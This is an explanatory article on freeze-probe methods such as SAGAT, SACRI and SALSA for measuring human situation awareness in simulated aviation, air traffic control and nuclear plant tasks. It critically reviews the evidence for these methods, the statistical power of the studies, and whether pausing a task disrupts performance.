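# Freeze probes: pausing a task to measure situation awareness, and what the method implies for questioning AI research agents

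## What is situation awareness, and why stop a simulation to measure it?

A freeze probe measures how much people understand of a situation while they are working in it. The experimenter runs a realistic simulation of a job such as flying a plane or directing air traffic, stops it without warning, hides the displays and asks the operator, the person doing the job, a set of questions. The operator answers from memory, and the experimenter checks the answers against what was happening in the simulation when it stopped. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have used the method since the late 1980s, mostly to compare displays and degrees of automation.

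Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, tried a version of the freeze probe on twenty working air traffic controllers in Atlanta. The controllers watched re-creations of real incidents in which a colleague had let aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Each re-creation covered the ten minutes before the incident, with the radar picture synchronized with the recorded radio traffic. The screen went blank twice, two minutes before the incident and at the moment it happened. The controllers knew that stops would come, but not when. At each stop they received a map showing their sector's boundaries and airways but no aircraft. They had to mark every aircraft they knew of, then add its call sign, altitude, speed and heading, whether it was climbing or turning, and which sector it would enter next. How much they could fill in depended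 on the number of aircraft and on how hard they felt they were working. Under heavy load, they seemed to stop tracking some aircraft so that they could keep track of more important ones.

The standard form of the method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Unlike in the Atlanta study, the operator runs the task instead of watching a replay, and the stops come at random times.

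### The three levels

Mica Endsley, the engineer who devised SAGAT, summed up situation awareness as "knowing what is going on". Most of the field uses her formal definition, which has three levels. At Level 1, a person perceives what is in the environment; at Level 2, they understand what it means for the task; and at Level 3, they project what will happen next. Some researchers doubt that the term "situation awareness" refers to any single thing.

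The questions in the Atlanta study illustrate the three levels. "What is this aircraft's altitude?" is a Level 1 query, because the number was on the screen and the controller only had to take it in. "Which pairs of aircraft have lost separation?" is Level 2, because the controller has to compare the positions and altitudes of two aircraft and apply a rule, which then required aircraft flying on instruments below 29,000 feet to be at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. "Which aircraft will leave the sector in the next two minutes?" is Level 3. A controller could know the altitude and heading of two aircraft and still not have noticed that they were converging.

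The levels matter for fixing problems because the remedies differ. An operator who never saw a reading may need a better display, while one who saw it and misread its meaning may need training. Endsley reviewed major airline accidents involving pilot error and found a situation awareness problem in 88% of them. Of those problems, 72% were failures of perception, 22% of comprehension and 6% of projection. A later analysis of 33 incidents involving controllers found a similar split of 69, 19 and 12%. These proportions are rough at best. The controller incidents came from a voluntary reporting scheme, and Endsley and Rodgers point out that accounts written after the event are often incomplete or biased and often don't make clear why the error occurred.

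### The problem Endsley set out to solve

Endsley described SAGAT in a 1987 report for the aircraft maker Northrop and in a conference paper the following year. She first developed it for fighter aircraft, according to the abstract of *Objective evaluation of situation awareness for dynamic decision makers in teleoperations*. Designers comparing two cockpit displays in a simulator need to know which one keeps the pilot better informed, but they can't observe a pilot's awareness directly.

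The easiest approach is to let the pilots fly the mission and then have them rate their own awareness. By then they have forgotten some of what they knew halfway through, and they also know how the mission ended. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowing the outcome can bias the ratings, since people may rate their awareness generously after doing well, even if it was poor, and mark it down after doing badly.

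Asking sooner would not fix the other problem with self-ratings, which is that people cannot report what they have failed to notice. In a US Federal Aviation Administration experiment, described in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999), controllers worked simulated traffic normally in some sessions and only monitored it in others, with moderate or heavy traffic. During each session the experimenters asked questions about the traffic and timed the answers. Controllers answered more slowly when they were only monitoring, and much more slowly when the monitored traffic was heavy. After monitoring, they also put fewer aircraft back in the right place on the map. Yet in their questionnaires they reported no loss of awareness from monitoring, although they did say that heavy traffic had made them less aware of aircraft positions and possible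 conflicts.

Mistakes in real operations are too rare for the design team to learn much by counting them instead of listening to pilots. American en route centers recorded 430 separation errors in 1993 while handling about 37 million aircraft, or roughly one for every 86,000. A harder simulation can produce more mistakes, but they would still be only loosely related to awareness. A controller may overlook two converging aircraft that happen to pass safely at different altitudes, or may see a conflict in good time and handle it badly.

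Endsley's solution was to ask operators about the situation itself, during the task. She gives her reasons in a chapter of the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). Operators answer while the situation is still fresh in their minds. The experimenter can mark the answers right or wrong, so the result doesn't depend on operators' opinions of their own awareness. Pausing the simulation also means that operators don't have to fly and answer at the same time. The method requires a simulator that can stop on command, and the researcher must analyze in detail what the job requires people to know before writing any queries.

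### The other ways of measuring it

Freeze probes compete with several other families of measures.

| Method | What the researcher collects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | The operator's own scores on a scale, usually after the trial | Tends to follow confidence and workload more than knowledge |
| Observer rating | An expert's scores for the operator's behavior | Behavior is visible, understanding is not |
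| Performance | Errors, reaction times, outcomes | Skill and luck affect the result as well |
| Eye tracking | Where the operator looks, and for how long | Reaches Level 1 at most, and varies with workload |
| Probe | Answers to factual questions about the situation | Interrupts the operator, and each job needs its own questions |

The best-known self-rating is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Most studies that used SART alongside probes found no significant correlation between the two, but that alone does not show which measure is flawed. The stronger evidence against SART is that its scores correlate with how heavy people feel their workload is, and that self-ratings in general correlate with how confident people are. Confidence is still useful to measure, because an operator who wrongly feels well informed will not look again.

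Observer ratings are common in medicine, where a trained colleague scores a surgeon or an anesthetist on a checklist of skills. Moens and colleagues report that scores for situation awareness are often less reliable than scores for other skills on the same checklist, presumably because observers can't hear awareness the way they hear communication. Eye tracking can run continuously without disturbing anyone. Of ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a close variant, four found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. A weak match is unsurprising, since a person can look straight at a reading without taking it in.

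Researchers can also use probes without a freeze. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), they ask questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible.

### What a good measure has to do

Four terms come up often in arguments over these methods. Sensitivity is how often a measure detects a difference where one should exist, such as between an expert and a novice or between a clear display and a cluttered one. Predictive validity is how well the answers forecast performance or decisions. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result under the same conditions. Intrusiveness is any change in performance or workload that measuring causes.

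To test a measure's sensitivity, somebody has to decide beforehand which conditions ought to differ, and that decision comes from the theory under test. Gary Reid, who worked on measuring mental workload for the US Air Force, discussed this problem in his chapter of Garland and Endsley. When people asked him what good a measure was if it only confirmed the obvious, he replied that it had better confirm the obvious, because otherwise nobody has grounds to trust it where the answer is not obvious. If it fails, either the measure is poor or the idea behind it is wrong, and you can't tell which from the failure alone.

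Reliability is hard to establish for a state that changes from minute to minute. Reid described a volunteer who performed the same laboratory task on a Friday and the following Monday, and rated its workload much higher the second time, after spending the weekend sick in bed. Reid wrote that a skeptic would conclude that illness had distorted the measurement, while a believer would conclude that the task really was more work for a sick person. Situation awareness raises the same difficulty, and there is little evidence on the reliability of SAGAT. One review looked for such evidence in five studies and found it in two, where it was favorable but of low quality. In a study of nursing students, a standard index of how closely the items in a test relate to one another ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. The index normally runs from 0 to 1, and values above 0.7 are usually considered acceptable.

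### Two attempts to add up the evidence

Hundreds of studies have used these methods, and two large syntheses try to draw them together. Endsley published one in *Human Factors* in 2021, comparing SAGAT with SPAM across 243 papers. It is labelled a meta-analysis, but it mostly counts statistically significant results (those that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty). Most meta-analyses instead combine the effect sizes from each study into one estimate, giving more weight to larger studies. Endsley gave each study one point for a significant result in the expected direction, half a point if it came close, and nothing otherwise. A method's score is the share of possible points that its studies earned. SAGAT scored 85.5% on sensitivity across 152 studies. This score reflects how often researchers detected a difference with SAGAT, not how large the differences were.

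The counting causes more trouble when a paper reports several results, as most of the papers on predictive validity did. There, one significant correlation between awareness and performance was enough for the full point, however many others came to nothing. Endsley's defense was that no one should expect every aspect of awareness to bear on every measure of performance, so the fair test is whether any of them did. The premise is reasonable. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that the procedure treats a result as relevant only because it came out significant, and that a hypothesis can hardly fail a test of that kind. (They cite the synthesis as Endsley 2019, the year it appeared online.)

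Their arithmetic shows that the scoring is generous. The typical paper tested 24 people and reported three correlations for a given measure. If the true correlation is a moderate 0.29, a single test on 24 people reaches significance about 41% of the time. If the three tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches significance is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%. Even with no true relationship, such a paper would earn the full point about 14% of the time.

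Endsley also reported average correlations, but she averaged only those that had reached or approached significance. The mean for the three main types of probe was 0.46. When Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and included all 241 reported correlations, the mean fell to 0.29. Awareness was still associated with performance, but the average correlation was a bit under two-thirds of Endsley's figure. Endsley also invented the technique that came out ahead, which isn't evidence of error but makes choices about which correlations to include matter more.

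The other synthesis, a 2026 paper by Moens and colleagues, also in *Human Factors*, is a review of reviews. The team searched five databases up to February 2025 and kept 14 systematic reviews, which together covered at least 477 separate studies and 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. They found little evidence of validity or reliability for most of the tools. SAGAT had the most evidence, and they recommend it as current best practice, but warn that freezing the task is impractical in many real settings.

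Moens and colleagues state that all the evidence they cite for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, so their support for SAGAT is not independent of hers. They also mention the criticism by Bakdash's group, and they note that researchers often validate other tools against SAGAT or the three-level theory behind it, which favors SAGAT in any comparison. Only four of the 14 reviews reported checking the quality of the studies they included. In SAGAT's favor, Endsley's reviews summarize more than 200 studies by many different teams in many lines of work, so the underlying evidence comes from a much wider group of researchers than the reviews do.

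## How is a freeze-probe study designed, run and scored?

Much of the work in a SAGAT study comes before the simulation starts. The researchers must find out what people in the job need to know, write questions whose answers they can check, and plan enough stops to collect a useful number of answers. Endsley set out rules for all this in her 1995 chapter, many of them meant to keep operators from preparing for the test instead of doing the job.

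### Finding out what the operator needs to know

The questions come from a goal-directed task analysis, a series of interviews in which analysts work down from an operator's goals to the decisions each goal involves, and then to the information each decision requires. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, includes a step-by-step guide by Debra Jones and Endsley. The analysts first read manuals and job descriptions so they can follow the jargon. Then they interview experienced operators one at a time, because a talkative expert can dominate a group. They sort their notes into a draft hierarchy of goals, show part of it to the next expert, correct it and repeat the process. Three to ten sessions are common. A larger group of experts then checks the finished analysis for gaps and mistakes. The analysts can also watch people at work and find out why someone looks up information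 that the analysis doesn't mention.

Experts often begin with raw data. A pilot may say she needs to know her altitude, and the interviewer then asks what she uses it for. If she says she compares it with the altitude the controller gave her and with the height of the ground, both comparisons go on the list as Level 2 requirements. Another expert may start with a higher-level judgment, such as the enemy's strength, and the interviewer asks what he has to know to make it. The list includes the information needed but not the instruments that supply it, so it has "altitude" rather than "altimeter reading". Researchers can then use the same questions to compare two cockpits that show altitude differently.

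Jones and Endsley acknowledge that the analysis involves a fair amount of subjective judgment. Some requirements don't belong to a single level. The distance between two aircraft is Level 2 if the controller needs the current distance, and Level 3 if she needs to know what it will be in a few minutes. Experts also differ in what information they use. When one says he never considers some item, the guide recommends keeping it if others do use it, since he may never have been in a situation where it mattered. The guide also advises against phrasing decisions as yes-or-no questions, but its sample chart for an army intelligence officer includes "Can I safely deploy my assets?"

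All this takes time, even for a narrow task. Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021) worked with eight St. Lawrence pilots to gather material for SAGAT queries about one maneuver, docking a ship (*Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*). Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) consider the effort justified when the military tests a system meant to improve awareness, such as a command-and-control system (*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*). For equipment that only has to avoid reducing awareness, they suggest that an established self-rating may be enough. That advice seems risky, because the controllers in Willems and Truitt's experiment didn't notice their own loss of awareness.

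### Writing the queries

A query needs an answer that the researchers can establish. The answer to "What is your altitude?" is easy to check because the simulator records altitude. "Will you clear the ridge ahead on your present course?" takes a calculation or an expert's judgment, but it has a right answer. "Is the flight going well?" has no right answer, so it belongs in a questionnaire.

Operators may fill in a number, choose from a list or mark a map. Controllers always start with the map, according to *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, a review by Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003) for the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL. Further questions can then refer to the aircraft the controllers have marked, as in the Atlanta study.

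A list of options is convenient, but it lets operators guess correctly. Suppose that each query has three options and that operators pick at random when they don't know the answer. Someone who knows 70% of the answers will score 80% on average, and someone who knows 50% will score about 67%. The 20-point difference in knowledge shrinks to about 13 points in the scores, which is harder to detect. A query also can't show which of two displays is better if it is so easy that everybody gets it right or so hard that nobody does.

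### Running the session

Before the scored trials, the operators learn what each query means and practice answering. Endsley recommends training runs with frequent stops, and found that people were usually comfortable with the procedure after three to five stops. Without practice, some early mistakes would come from confusion about the queries. A pilot might know her altitude but be unsure whether the question means height above sea level or above the ground. The experimenter also tells operators to do their job as they normally would and to treat the queries as secondary.

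The stops then come at random times, because earlier studies had shown that operators work out the pattern if freezes coincide with particular events or come at the same times in every trial. Someone who expects a stop can take a last careful look around. Also, if the simulation always stops just after an enemy aircraft appears, a pilot who hasn't seen the aircraft can infer that it is there.

Endsley limits the randomness with an informal rule. No freeze comes in the first three to five minutes, because operators need time to build up a picture of the situation, or within a minute of another freeze. A random schedule will catch some dull moments along with the critical ones, which Endsley considers an advantage because the answers then cover a variety of situations. Researchers can separate busy moments from quiet ones when they analyze the data. The schedule is less convenient for studying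 one brief event, because most freezes will miss it.

When the simulation freezes, the displays go blank or the operators turn away from them so that they can't look up the answers. Otherwise, the researchers would measure how quickly people can find information rather than whether they already had it. Operators who share a simulation stop and restart together, and they may not talk during the stop, since one could tell another what he had missed.

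There is often no time to ask everything, so each stop uses a random selection from the full set of queries. Random selection also hides what the experimenter thinks is important. Suppose an enemy aircraft has just appeared behind a fighter pilot, who hasn't noticed it. If the experimenter asked only about the most urgent matters, the question would alert the pilot, and he would look for the aircraft as soon as the simulation resumed. Operators must also try to answer questions that seem unimportant to them. The pilot might see no point in a question about the area behind him because he doesn't know that anything is there.

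Experimenters sometimes want to include one particular query at every stop, for instance when testing a display that should improve one kind of knowledge. Endsley allows this as long as each stop also includes a random sample from the whole set. If every question were about fuel, pilots would soon watch the fuel gauge more closely. Their answers would improve, but they might neglect something the experimenter was no longer asking about. She wrote that such cueing cannot occur when the queries cover everything the job requires, which is a reasonable expectation but needs testing.

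Operators who are unsure of an answer should guess, because people at work rely on experience to fill gaps. A controller who hasn't checked an airliner's speed still has a fair idea of how fast such aircraft normally fly, and she would act on that idea if she had to. If she left the answer blank, her score would understate what she had to work with. Operators who don't feel able to guess can go on to the next question. The drawback of encouraging guesses is that researchers can't tell from a correct answer whether the controller read the speed or assumed a typical one, and the actual speed differs from the typical one when an aircraft does something unusual.

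The simulation resumes after a fixed time, often two minutes or less, even if the operators haven't answered every question. The fixed limit makes the interruption equally long for everyone, so nobody can return to the task sooner by rushing. Endsley reports no ill effects on performance from stops of two minutes, or from as many as three stops in a 15-minute trial. If researchers also want to measure performance, she suggests running half of the trials without stops as a precaution.

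Researchers don't always keep to these rules. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether memory exercises would improve awareness in a flight simulator. Of their 38 young air force participants, 20 spent two weeks on a task that involved keeping track of a sequence of squares and spoken numbers. Everyone flew a demanding scenario before and after. The simulator froze at six preset points, each at the end of one part of the flight test, and participants answered 38 queries in batches of four to eight. Each person's score was their total number of correct answers. Scores rose significantly in the group that did the exercises but not in the control group.

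By the second flight, the participants could have known when the stops would come. If the queries were also the same, as the description of the study suggests, they could have known what to look out for. The control group had the same opportunity, so this wouldn't explain the result by itself, but people who have just practiced holding things in memory may be better at using this knowledge. Random stops and randomly chosen queries would have made that explanation much less plausible. The single score also doesn't show which kinds of knowledge improved.

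### Scoring the answers

At each freeze, the simulator's computer saves the true value of everything it can supply, but it has no answer for many Level 2 and Level 3 queries. For those, Endsley recommends that an experienced observer with access to all the information give the answer a person with perfect knowledge would give. This standard is demanding because the observer may know things that no display showed the operator.

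Researchers then score each answer as right or wrong. If the answer is a number, they set a tolerance band around the true value. Endsley's example allows an error of up to 10 miles per hour in ground speed. If the true speed is 450, a pilot who answers 445 is right and one who answers 430 is wrong. Recording the size of every error would preserve more information, but she found right-or-wrong scoring easier to work with. If the band is so narrow that almost everyone is wrong, or so wide that almost everyone is right, the study can miss a real difference between two displays. It makes sense to choose the width before seeing any data, based on how much precision the job requires.

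A query that an operator reads but leaves blank counts as wrong, while queries that didn't come up at that stop aren't scored. Since a wrong guess scores no worse than a blank, an operator who wants a high score should always guess, which fits the instructions.

The researchers calculate the percentage of correct answers to each query under each condition, then compare the conditions separately for each query. A new display might help pilots keep track of enemy aircraft but make them lose track of their fuel, and a total score could then show no change. Separate comparisons also make false positives more likely. With 20 queries and the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the tests are independent. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a threshold of about 0.0026 for each query.

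### How many answers are enough?

Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers per query in each condition had been adequate in studies where the same operators worked under every condition. Each stop uses only some of the queries, so a study needs more stops than the number of answers it wants per query. For example, if 12 operators each fly two trials with each display, and each trial has three stops, there are 72 stops per display. If each stop uses half of the queries, each query gets about 36 answers per display.

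To see what such numbers can show, imagine a query that operators answer correctly 42 times out of 60 with display A and 30 times out of 60 with display B, or 70% against 50%. A chi-square test compares these counts with the ones to expect if the display made no difference. Overall, 72 of the 120 answers are correct, so the expected counts for each display are 36 correct and 24 wrong. For each of the four counts, the researcher squares the difference from the expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results:

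χ² = (42 − 36)²/36 + (30 − 36)²/36 + (18 − 24)²/24 + (30 − 24)²/24 = 1 + 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5.0

If the displays were equally good, a value this large would turn up about 2.5% of the time, so the difference is statistically significant. With only 20 answers per display and the same percentages (14 correct against 10), chi-square would be 1.67. A value that large would turn up by chance about 20% of the time, so the researchers could conclude very little.

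The lower end of Endsley's range, 30 answers per display, is too small for this example. It gives a chi-square of 2.5, and a difference of 20 points needs about 47 answers per display to reach significance. Even 60 answers may not be enough, because the percentages in any one study will vary around the true ones. If the true rates are 70% and 50%, a study with 60 independent answers per display will find a significant difference about 61% of the time, and one with 30 will find it about 35% of the time. A query may therefore show no significant difference simply because it had too few answers.

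The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which is rarely true. Ten answers from one pilot give less information than one answer from each of ten pilots, because a pilot who is good at tracking altitude will tend to be right every time. Suppose six pilots use each display, no pilot uses both, and each pilot answers the query ten times. If answers from the same pilot have a correlation of just 0.1, the 60 answers per display carry about as much information as 32 independent ones. Chi-square then falls from 5.0 to about 2.6, and the difference is no longer significant.

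If the same pilots use both displays, the researchers can compare each pilot's scores on the two, which removes much of the variation between people. Endsley mentions Cochran's Q, a test for right-or-wrong answers from the same people under several conditions. She also allows analysis of variance, a standard method for comparing averages, if the researchers first transform the percentages to suit it. Today many researchers would use a regression model for right-or-wrong data that accounts for differences between operators. Whichever method they use, adding operators will usually help more than adding stops for the same few operators.

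### SACRI: detecting what has changed

Percentage scores can mislead when a query asks whether something has changed. An operator who always reports a change will never miss one, and will look well informed as long as most things are changing. Researchers at Halden in Norway scored answers differently in the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), their adaptation of SAGAT for nuclear power plants.

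SACRI covers 35 quantities in the plant, such as the water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. There are three questions about each quantity, 105 in all: how it has developed in the recent past, how it compares with its normal value, and how it will develop over the next few minutes. Operators choose answers such as "increase", "same" or "decrease" rather than recalling exact figures. The simulated faults last around two hours. At unpredictable points, the researchers freeze the simulator and turn the operators away from the displays. A computer then picks 12 questions at random, spread evenly over the parts of the plant and the three time frames. One scenario had 13 freezes. At every freeze, the researchers also ask how the operators see the situation in relation to their goals. These open answers don't count toward the score, but they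 help the researchers interpret it.

The researchers score the other answers against the simulator's log. If a quantity has drifted significantly, the answer is a hit when the operator reports the drift and a miss when the operator doesn't. If the quantity has stayed steady, reporting a drift is a false alarm and reporting none is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of significant drifts that the operator reported. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of steady quantities that the operator reported as drifting.

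This way of sorting answers comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". SACRI measures the first with a statistic called A′ ("A prime"). When the hit rate is at least as high as the false alarm rate, the usual formula is:

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

For example, an operator who answers 20 questions about drifting quantities and 20 about steady ones, with 16 hits and 6 false alarms, has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.3. A′ is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.5) / (4 × 0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.83. A perfect operator would score 1, and one who couldn't tell drifting quantities from steady ones would score 0.5. A colleague with the same hit rate but a false alarm rate of 0.6 would score only about 0.69, although the two would look equally good if the researchers counted only hits.

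The Halden team tried SACRI in four small studies. In one, six members of the laboratory's staff took part, and their scores largely followed the order of competence the researchers had predicted. Scores also fell just after something went wrong in the plant. A less expected result was that the three best-qualified staff members averaged 0.62 with a live list of alarms and 0.81 when the list had stopped updating. The researchers suggested that the live list, on top of a graphical overview of the alarms, gave them too much to take in. With only three people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

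The same study found no significant correlations among the scores for past, present and future, and the team took this as a sign that SACRI measures separate components of awareness. This is weak evidence, because with six participants only very strong correlations would be significant.

### Confidence, relevance and queries without a freeze

McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, used signal detection theory with true-or-false statements. Participants decide whether a statement about the situation is true, then rate their confidence on a five-point scale. In a two-week military exercise, 58 players in five countries worked together online on a fictional crisis. Every two hours they stopped to judge five statements without consulting one another or the shared database.

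Half of the statements were false. Writing believable false statements took some care, because adding "not" to a true statement often makes it look like a trick. The team therefore asked people who knew nothing about the scenario to guess from the wording alone which statements were true, and rewrote the ones whose wording revealed the answer.

One national team accepted 81% of the true statements, while the other four averaged 68%. But it also accepted 45% of the false ones, the highest rate of any team. Its members were about as good as the other teams at telling true from false, but said "true" more often. They were also the least confident and underrated their own accuracy the most. How much they underrated it depends on how one converts a five-point scale into a percentage, so the order of the teams is more informative than the exact figures.

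Jeannot and colleagues object that SAGAT treats all aircraft as equal, although a controller may have good reason to ignore some. SALSA, a German method for air traffic control, addresses this. The simulation stops, for example 13 times in 45 minutes, and each time the controller answers 13 questions about one highlighted aircraft. Its developers, Hauß, Gauss and Eyferth, describe how experts later watch a replay and rate how relevant each item was at that moment. Only correct answers about relevant items count, so a controller isn't penalised for forgetting the speed of an aircraft that threatens no one. The scores therefore depend heavily on the experts' ratings, which are made after the event.

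The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed SAVANT, which combines features of SAGAT and SPAM. According to Jeannot and colleagues, the simulation keeps running while controllers answer, and only the information being asked about disappears from the screen. A query might concern the relation between two aircraft, which stay visible while the relevant data disappear from their labels. The score reflects both speed and accuracy.

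In an FAA experiment with 16 controllers, the query appeared on the radar screen for three seconds. A copy of the traffic picture, with the relevant data hidden, then replaced the normal display for nine seconds while the controller clicked on an aircraft to answer. The traffic kept moving, but controllers lost their normal view of it for about 12 seconds. The experiment also used SAGAT, but only at the end of each scenario. Scenario length varied from 33 to 40 minutes, presumably so that controllers couldn't predict when the questions would come. Stopping at the end can't disturb later work, but it yields only one set of answers from each run of more than half an hour.

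## Does stopping the task change how people perform afterwards?

In most SAGAT studies, the task resumes after each stop, and researchers often want to measure both what the operators know and how well they perform. If a stop changes how people work afterwards, the performance figures no longer describe the normal job, and the answers at later stops may also be distorted. Endsley called this the greatest concern people had about her method, and she tested it in two experiments, both published in 1995.

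### Endsley's two experiments

In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley stopped the simulator one, two or three times per trial, for 30, 60 or 120 seconds. She found no effect on operators' performance from either the number of stops or their length. Her advice that stops can safely last two minutes rests largely on this result.

But comparing trials with and without stops can't show whether expecting questions changes performance. A pilot who knows that questions may come could fly differently from the start, whether or not the simulator stops. The two kinds of trial would then look alike, even though neither showed her normal flying.

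Endsley therefore ran another experiment to test whether the possibility of a stop was enough to affect performance. Six former military fighter pilots, with an average of about 2,800 hours of military flying, each flew 15 simulated missions alone against four computer-controlled enemy aircraft. They had to shoot down as many as they could and survive. Before five of the missions, Endsley told the pilot she would measure only performance. Before the other ten, she said there might also be a stop for questions. She stopped five of those ten once, at a random moment, for two minutes. The missions came in random order.

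This design separates two possible effects. If expecting a stop changes how pilots fly, their results should differ between unstopped missions with and without the warning. If the stop itself affects performance, results should differ between warned missions that were stopped and warned missions that were not.

Endsley concluded that neither a stop nor the threat of one has a significant impact on performance. She used analysis of variance, whose F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them and should be around 1 if the conditions make no difference. For enemy aircraft shot down, F(2, 87) was 0.15 (p = 0.86), and the number was almost the same in all three conditions. For the pilots' own losses, F(2, 87) was 1.53 (p = 0.22). These losses were slightly higher when pilots expected a stop that never came, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.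 The pilots said afterwards that the warning had been irrelevant to them.

### How much harm could the experiment have missed?

Too few missions can hide a real effect, just as too few answers to a query can. The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and a rough calculation is possible for the pilots' losses. Each pilot flew a single aircraft, so every mission ended with that aircraft either lost or not. There were 30 missions in each condition. Suppose that pilots lost their aircraft about half the time. The smallest difference between two conditions that the study would detect with 80% power is then

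(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30) = 2.8 × 0.129 ≈ 0.36

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of an outcome that happens half the time. So stops would have had to change the loss rate by about 36 percentage points, for instance from 32% to 68%, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It had about a one in three chance of detecting a 20-point rise, which would be a serious problem, and about a 12% chance of detecting a 10-point rise. Detecting a 10-point rise with 80% power would take about 390 missions per condition.

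The analysis also treats the 90 missions as if 90 different pilots had flown them; the 87 in its F statistic is 90 missions minus 3 conditions. Every pilot flew in every condition, so accounting for which pilot flew each mission would have made the analysis more sensitive. For example, if three of the pilots usually lost 20% of their missions and the other three 80%, the detectable difference would fall from 36 points to about 29, which is still very large.

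However, six pilots is a small sample to generalize from. Stops might upset some people and give others time to think, and the average could hide both effects. Each pilot flew only five missions in each condition, so one lost aircraft changes a pilot's loss rate by 20 percentage points. This makes it impossible to tell whether a pilot reacted badly to stops or just had a bad day.

Endsley's choice of measure may matter more than the number of missions. Kills and losses add up over a whole mission, including the part before the stop, which the stop itself can't have affected, though expecting one could. Suppose a pilot is twice as likely as usual to get shot down in the first 15 seconds after the simulator restarts. In a ten-minute mission where the risk is otherwise constant and half the pilots lose their aircraft, that would raise the loss rate from 50% to about 51%. No experiment of a realistic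 size would detect that difference. A researcher might find the effect quickly by timing the pilot's first few actions after the restart and comparing them with actions at similar moments in uninterrupted missions.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. This works well when researchers hope to find a difference, because a small or careless study will usually fail to find one. But if they hope to find no difference, a small or careless study is more likely to give them the result they want.

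Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that there is a difference large enough to matter. The researchers set that threshold before collecting data, say at 10 percentage points in the loss rate in either direction. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points.

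With 30 missions per condition and a loss rate of one half, the interval would extend about 21 percentage points on either side of the observed difference. So even if pilots had lost the same number of aircraft in two conditions, Endsley could have ruled out only differences larger than about 21 points. If stops really make no difference, she would have needed about 430 missions per condition for an 80% chance of passing the test with a 10-point margin. Whether an aircraft is lost is a yes-or-no outcome, which provides especially little information. A finer measure, such as the time a pilot takes to respond to a new threat, would need fewer missions.

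None of this suggests that stops do harm. Kills were nearly equal with and without a stop, and losses were slightly higher in missions without one. But the experiment supports only the conclusion that a single stop doesn't have a huge effect on how a mission turns out, which is narrower than Endsley's.

### The wider record

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) also checked other researchers' studies for signs of intrusiveness and again concluded that SAGAT isn't intrusive. Moens and colleagues report that none of the 11 studies that examined SAGAT's effect found harm.

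SAGAT did have a small effect in a simulated submarine task, where people tracked other vessels from sonar and tactical displays (Loft and colleagues, 2015, *Situation Awareness Measures for Simulated Submarine Track Management*). It slightly increased how heavy their workload felt, but they performed no worse. A small rise in workload might matter more for people who are already close to their limit.

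The 11 studies that found no drop in performance are good evidence against large effects of stopping, but weak evidence against modest ones. Suppose each study was as small as the fighter experiment and stops raise the loss rate by 10 points. Each study would then miss the effect about 88% of the time, and all 11 would miss it about a quarter of the time (0.88¹¹ ≈ 0.25). If stops raised the loss rate by 20 points, all 11 would miss the effect only about 1% of the time. Counting significant results favors SAGAT here too, because a study too small to detect harm counts as evidence that stops are harmless.

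Still, counting studies can reveal harm when there is enough of it. The same review found that SPAM had negative effects on performance or workload in six of 15 studies.

The evidence also covers some ways of stopping a task better than others. Endsley tested no more than three stops in a trial, but some studies with SACRI and SALSA used 13. Moens and colleagues recommend leaving three to six minutes between freezes, while Endsley recommends at least one. After only a minute, a controller may still be rebuilding her picture of the traffic when the next freeze begins.

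### What interruptions do in other tasks

Research on ordinary interruptions gives more reason to expect harm. Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton, two psychologists, set out an influential theory in *Memory for Goals* (2002). They treat a goal, such as "turn toward that aircraft", as a memory like any other. Each time a person recalls the goal it becomes more active, and with time it fades. People act on whichever goal is most active at the moment. After an interruption, the old goal has faded and must compete with whatever the person has been thinking about since. The theory puts a goal's activation at

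m = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has recalled the goal and T is the time since it was formed. Say a pilot decides to turn toward an enemy aircraft, and over the next ten seconds recalls that intention ten times. Its activation is ln(10/√10), or about 1.15. If the simulator now stops for two minutes and she thinks about other things, T grows to 130 seconds and activation falls to about −0.13. After a stop of only 30 seconds it would be 0.46. More than half of the fading over two minutes therefore happens in the first 30 seconds, which means that comparing short stops with long ones, as Endsley did, is a weaker test than comparing stops with no stop at all.

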